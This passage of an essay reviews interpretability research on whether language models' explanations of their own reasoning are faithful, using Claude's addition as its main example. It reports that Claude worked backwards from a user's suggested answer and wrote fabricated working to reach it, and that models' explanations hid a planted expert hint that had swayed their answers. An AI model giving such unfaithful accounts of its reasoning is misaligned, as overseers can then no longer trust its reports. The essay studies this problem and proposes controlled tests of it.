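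Lindsey and colleagues argue that Claude learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another. Training on text adjusts a model's weights to make the next token in the text more likely. When the text is "36+59=95", training can reinforce any internal method that makes 95 more likely, and the text doesn't describe that method. When the text is a person's explanation of a sum, training makes the model more likely to produce the words that people write, such as "carried the 1".

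This process never compares the model's explanation with its calculation. A model that adds with an estimate and a lookup table, but describes carrying when it explains addition, can predict both sums and explanations well. An accurate description of its own method would be a worse prediction of what a human author wrote next.

Later training on conversations may not correct this. The people or programs that rate a model's replies usually see only the text, so they would probably give a clear account of column addition a good rating whether or not the model had added that way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) concludes that models' explanations of themselves are unlikely to come from genuine introspection.

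This account makes several predictions about addition:

- Models that add in different ways should still explain 36+59 in the same way.
- Extra training on texts in which people round 59 to 60 should change the explanation, but have little effect on how the model gets 95.
- Changing the calculation inside the model, without changing the conversation, should not change the explanation.

No one seems to have tested these predictions. Lindsey and colleagues did not trace the words of Claude's explanation, so their account of where those words came from is an inference.

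They did trace the written working in another calculation, which suggests that such tests are feasible. They asked Claude for an answer based on the cosine of a large number, which it can't calculate directly, and told it that the user had got 4. In its working, Claude multiplied an intermediate value of 0.8 by 5. The attribution graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers suggested other answers, Claude's working consistently ended at those.

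For the square root of 0.64, by contrast, Claude did compute the square root of 64, as its working indicated. This fits the account of Lindsey and colleagues. If models learn to explain from people, their explanations should be right whenever their method matches the usual human one. But Claude wrote this working before its answer, so the example doesn't show how it would have explained the answer afterwards.

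### A justification or a history

Claude's explanation may be meant to support its answer rather than describe what happened inside it. Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons that support the answer, not a trace of the process that produced it. By this standard, Claude's explanation is good because it describes a valid way to add 36 and 59 to get 95. Choi adds that people also explain their remarks by giving reasons, not by reporting the activity of their neurons.

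This argument works better for "why" questions than for the one Claude received, which asked how it got the answer. Claude also replied with an account of what it had done, although it could have justified the answer without one, for example by saying that 6 and 9 make 15.

An explanation can also usefully describe the method used, a level between supporting reasons and neural activity. A shopper who adds 36 and 59 by rounding can say so without knowing anything about her neurons. Claude could likewise have said that it estimated the sum and worked out the last digit separately.

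The comparison with people makes Claude's mistake less surprising. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that people also confabulate, giving sincere explanations that don't match the process behind their behaviour.

The views of Choi and of Lindsey and colleagues could both be partly right. Lindsey and colleagues report only one wording of the question, and trying another might help show how much each view explains. If Claude gave the school method only because the question invited a justification, it should answer differently when asked what it actually did rather than how the sum can be done. If it has only human explanations to draw on, it should describe the school method again or another human method.

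### Explanations that predict behaviour

Models' explanations of themselves do contain some information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of one answer helped other models predict its answers to related questions, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model. But the study also found serious failures. In a dilemma about whether to swerve around pedestrians, one model's choice contradicted its explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation.

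This kind of test works poorly for addition because a false explanation can predict the right answers. Anyone who believes that a model carries the one will correctly predict that it answers 89 to 36+53. Researchers could test the explanation only on the model's mistakes, for example by checking whether errors are more common in sums that require carrying, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for GPT-J.

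### Reporting preferences learned from examples

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that they could not have read about. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two OpenAI models, to make choices on behalf of 100 imaginary agents. One agent, called Macbeth, always chose between condos, and another, called Thor, between refrigerators. The two options in each choice differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. Each agent chose the option with the higher score:

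- score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is an attribute's value, rescaled so that attributes are comparable, and each w is a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 of each agent's choices during training, but never the weights.

The researchers used the trained models' new choices to estimate the weights they had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making a choice and report how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models couldn't look back at their choices and infer the weights from them. The table shows the correlation between the reported weights and those that guided the trained models' choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

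| Who reported the weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| The original model, without the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| The model trained on the agents' choices | .54 | .50 |
| The same model after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |

The models' reports accounted for 25–29% of the variation (the squared correlation) before the training on reports and 55–56% after it. During this training, the models saw the correct weights for half the agents. The researchers tested them on the other half, so the models could not have memorised the answers. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences they already had.

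Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. Learning a preference from examples might also teach a model to describe itself as having that preference. The model would then draw on stored knowledge about itself without examining the choice it was making.

The result also doesn't carry over directly to arithmetic. The weights describe how a model's choices depend on the options, so researchers can recover them from the choices alone. The equivalent description of addition is that the answer rises by one whenever either number rises by one. This description fits the school method, the Clock algorithm and Claude's two paths. To report which of these it used, a model would have to describe how it gets from the numbers to the answer.

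### Training a model to describe its own activity

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, came closer to this by training models to answer three kinds of question about their internal workings:

- What kind of text activates a particular feature?
- How would the output change if activity from another prompt replaced part of the model's activity?
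- How would the output change without a particular part of the prompt, such as a hint?

They used existing interpretability methods to find the correct answers, and trained the models on those.

A model could learn to answer such questions from general patterns, as an outside observer would. Li and colleagues therefore tested for privileged access, meaning an advantage that a model has in explaining itself. They trained several models to explain the same target model and compared the results. For the first kind of question, they inserted a feature directly into the explaining model's input, in place of a token, and asked what it represented. The target was Llama-3.1-8B:

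| Explaining model | Descriptions of new features, score out of 100 | Descriptions of the model's full activity at one token, correlation × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

A language model produced the scores in the first column by comparing each description with an existing one. The correlation in the second column measures how well the description predicted the activity on other text.

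Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B explained them, although only narrowly on the first measure. But the closely related Llama-3-8B explained them just as well, so the advantage does not come from information that only the model itself can access. Li and colleagues attribute it to similar internal activity, since a model can describe a feature more easily when its own features work in much the same way.

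Self-explanation also worked better on the other two kinds of question. After training, Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of 64% of the tests that replaced its activity, compared with 54% for Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same questions about Qwen, and 5% for Qwen without training. On questions about removing a hint, trained Qwen got 83% right, Llama 58% and untrained Qwen 9%. Untrained Qwen predicted that a hint would change its answer in only 8.6% of cases, though the researchers had chosen the cases so that it did in about half.

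These results are the most relevant to whether a model could learn to report its arithmetic, but Li and colleagues used facts, such as the country whose capital is Paris, and multiple-choice questions. They also told the explaining model which feature or change to consider, whereas a model asked how it got 95 would have to find the relevant activity in its own earlier processing. The explaining model was a copy of the target that had been trained further, so it described the target as it was before that training.

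Adapting the method to addition would require choosing questions carefully. Suppose researchers asked Llama what it would answer if activity from 36+53 replaced its activity for 36+59. Any model that can add could guess 89 without any information about Llama. Outcomes that don't follow from the arithmetic would be more informative. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the "ends in 9" features in Claude, it answered 91, which an observer could not have worked out from the sum.

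### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that recent studies have been too quick to conclude that models can introspect. They set two conditions:

- Privileged access: the report must depend on the model's internal states in a way that the input alone cannot account for.
- Second-order computation: the model must form a representation of its own states and base the report on that, instead of just being influenced by those states.

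To show why the first condition matters, Singh and colleagues re-examined a study in which researchers sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's internal response, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences. Singh's group trained simple classifiers on the sentences' token vectors before any layer had processed them. These classifiers did as well as the model or better, so the task didn't require access to the model's later activity.

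A second study tested whether models could tell how strongly they favoured their own knowledge over a false statement in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The models chose the correct category out of three 42 to 54% of the time. Classifiers that saw only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome" chose correctly 50 to 57% of the time.

Explanations of addition could easily fail the first condition in the same way, since a model can describe the schoolbook method using only the numbers in the question. Its reports would show access to its own method only if they changed when that method changed, even if the question stayed the same.

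The second condition is harder to test. Singh and colleagues imagine a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a model's activity exceeds some threshold. The rule could detect tampering reliably without representing anything about the model's own states. Similarly, a feature for "the sum is near 92" might make the word "about" more likely in a later explanation. The explanation would then depend on how the model had added, even if the model never represented that it had made an estimate.

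Singh and colleagues applied this argument to an experiment in which Lindsey planted a concept in a model's internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought. Anthropic introduces this research by comparing introspection to a person describing how they worked through a maths problem, but the experiment didn't involve calculations. Singh and colleagues added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its internal activity. In these trials, four open models often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish the two cases. They may have been responding to anything unusual.

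Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models may detect an injected concept without being able to name it. They tested Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B on 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent replies, depending on which layer they altered, but named the right concept in at most 14%. It reported none in 30 trials without an injection. When it named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time.

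Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but often make up what it was. There is also reason for caution, because in their controls Qwen said in 29% of replies at one setting that it felt as though it had hands. If models do fall back on a common answer when they lack information about their own states, the schoolbook account could be that answer for arithmetic, as "apple" is here.

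A user who wants to know how a model added may not need the model to meet the second condition. A report that reliably changes with the method would be useful even if it came from a simple learned connection. Training could create that connection, but only if the correct report differs between examples. If every example said that the model had estimated the sum and looked up the last digit, the model could learn to recite that sentence regardless of how it added.

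Multiplication offers examples that do differ, since Hong and colleagues found that four open models used their written partial products to answer some problems but not others. Researchers could train a model to report whether it had used them, then test it on new problems. To meet the first condition, the model would have to do better than a classifier that saw only the text of the problem and the working. It should also do better than a different model trained on the same examples, the comparison Li and colleagues used.

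### An influence that explanations leave out

Even if a model's report changes with its internal activity, researchers need to show that the relevant part of that activity caused the change. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for such evidence and applies it to a case with a known cause. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, and then explained their choices.

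Without the added sentence, three models chose the named wrong option about 22% of the time. Adding the sentence raised this by 64 to 68 percentage points. Yet in three of the four models that Eftekharizadeh tested, at most 1.8% of explanations attributed the answer to the expert, and in the fourth, 6.4% did.

The expert's opinion could still have influenced the explanations without appearing in them. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for signs that the models used information about the named option when they explained their answers. Three kinds of result can seem to show this but could also have more general causes: a few components account for most of an effect, activity copied from the answer changes the explanation, or a direction in the model's activity predicts which option the expert named. For example, copying in any unfamiliar activity might change what the model writes.

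Eftekharizadeh therefore compares each intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but lacks the information in question:

- specific effect = effect of the intervention − effect of the matched control

In the most striking case, a direction in one model's activity accounted for 95% of the variation in the named option on questions not used to find it. Intervening on this direction changed the explanation far more than intervening on a random direction with similar statistical properties. But when Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels and repeated the procedure, the resulting direction had an effect 61 to 76% as large. Most of the original effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had named.

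None of the favourable results in the first three models passed its control. One result in the fourth model did, but the intervention and its control changed the model's activity by different amounts. The comparison also changed both the option the expert named and whether the expert agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that access is "not established", because the information could have reached the explanation by a route the experiments didn't test.

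Research on addition has already run into a similar problem, with the apparent carry in Llama that *MIB* traced to the tens digit.

### Switching the last-digit path

The same standard could show whether a model's explanation of a sum depends on how the model added the numbers. Researchers would have to change the calculation without changing the text, because if they made Claude answer 98 instead of 95, the explanation might change in response to the new written answer.

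The sums 36+59 and 37+58 avoid this problem, because both equal 95. Claude should use its lookup feature for 6 and 9 in the first sum and its lookup feature for 7 and 8 in the second. Researchers could give Claude 36+59, replace the 6-and-9 feature with the 7-and-8 feature while it calculates, and check that it still answers 95. They would then ask how it got that answer.

The altered activity would have to remain available while Claude wrote its explanation. If the researchers cleared Claude's stored activity and had it reprocess the conversation from the text, the change would disappear.

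Claude's original explanation began by adding 6 and 9. If that explanation depended on the calculation, the swap should make "7+8" more likely at that point. If Claude composed the explanation from the text alone, the swap should make no difference, because the conversation still contains 36, 59 and 95. The effect might be too small to change the words, so researchers should also measure the probabilities of the two digits when Claude is about to write the first of them:

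- shift = log(P(7) ÷ P(6)) after the swap − log(P(7) ÷ P(6)) before the swap

As an invented example, suppose the probability of 7 rises from 0.1% to 1%, while that of 6 falls from 99% to 98%. Claude would still almost always write 6, but the ratio would have risen about tenfold. That would be evidence of access only if a matched control did not produce a similar rise. The controls that Eftekharizadeh recommends could take these forms:

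| Result that seems to show access | Other possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the shift | They matter for writing any explanation | Other components that are equally important for writing explanations |
| Activity from 37+58 changes the explanation | Any replaced activity would change it | Activity from 76+19, which also equals 95 but ends in 6 and 9 |
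| A direction predicts the last digits, and changing it changes the explanation | The digits are readable there, but the effect doesn't depend on them | A direction found by the same method after scrambling the digits |

Activity from 76+19 would probably change Claude less than activity from 37+58, because 76+19 already uses the right lookup feature. So the researchers would have to measure the size of each change and include a control of equal size. They should also choose the layers and the strength of the intervention before seeing its effect on the explanation, and repeat the test on many sums. *From Plausible to Actionable* adds that a model can explain the same answer differently each time, so one explanation per sum would not be enough.

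Only Anthropic can run this test on Claude, but others could try a version of it on Llama-3-8B, using the neurons that Baeumel and colleagues found to control the units digit. Baeumel and colleagues selected these neurons with three-digit sums that don't carry, so a suitable pair would be 347+231 and 346+232, which both equal 578. Anyone running the test would need to find the corresponding neurons in the version of Llama trained for conversation. Swapping such a large group of neurons could also disturb much more than the last digit.

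If the explanation shifted towards the swapped digits and the controls did not produce the same shift, the explanation would depend at least partly on the calculation behind the answer. It could still be inaccurate. For example, an explanation that described adding 7 and 8 and carrying the 1 would reflect the swap but include a carry that nobody has found. If nothing shifted, access would remain "not established", because the 6 and 9 in the question might affect the explanation more than a weak internal signal does.

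Researchers would also need to test whether a model trained to report its arithmetic describes the method it used. They could suppress the last-digit path on some sums and the magnitude path on others, and supply the correct answer in the text each time. An accurate report would leave out the suppressed path, while a model that had only learned about Claude's two paths from text would still describe both.
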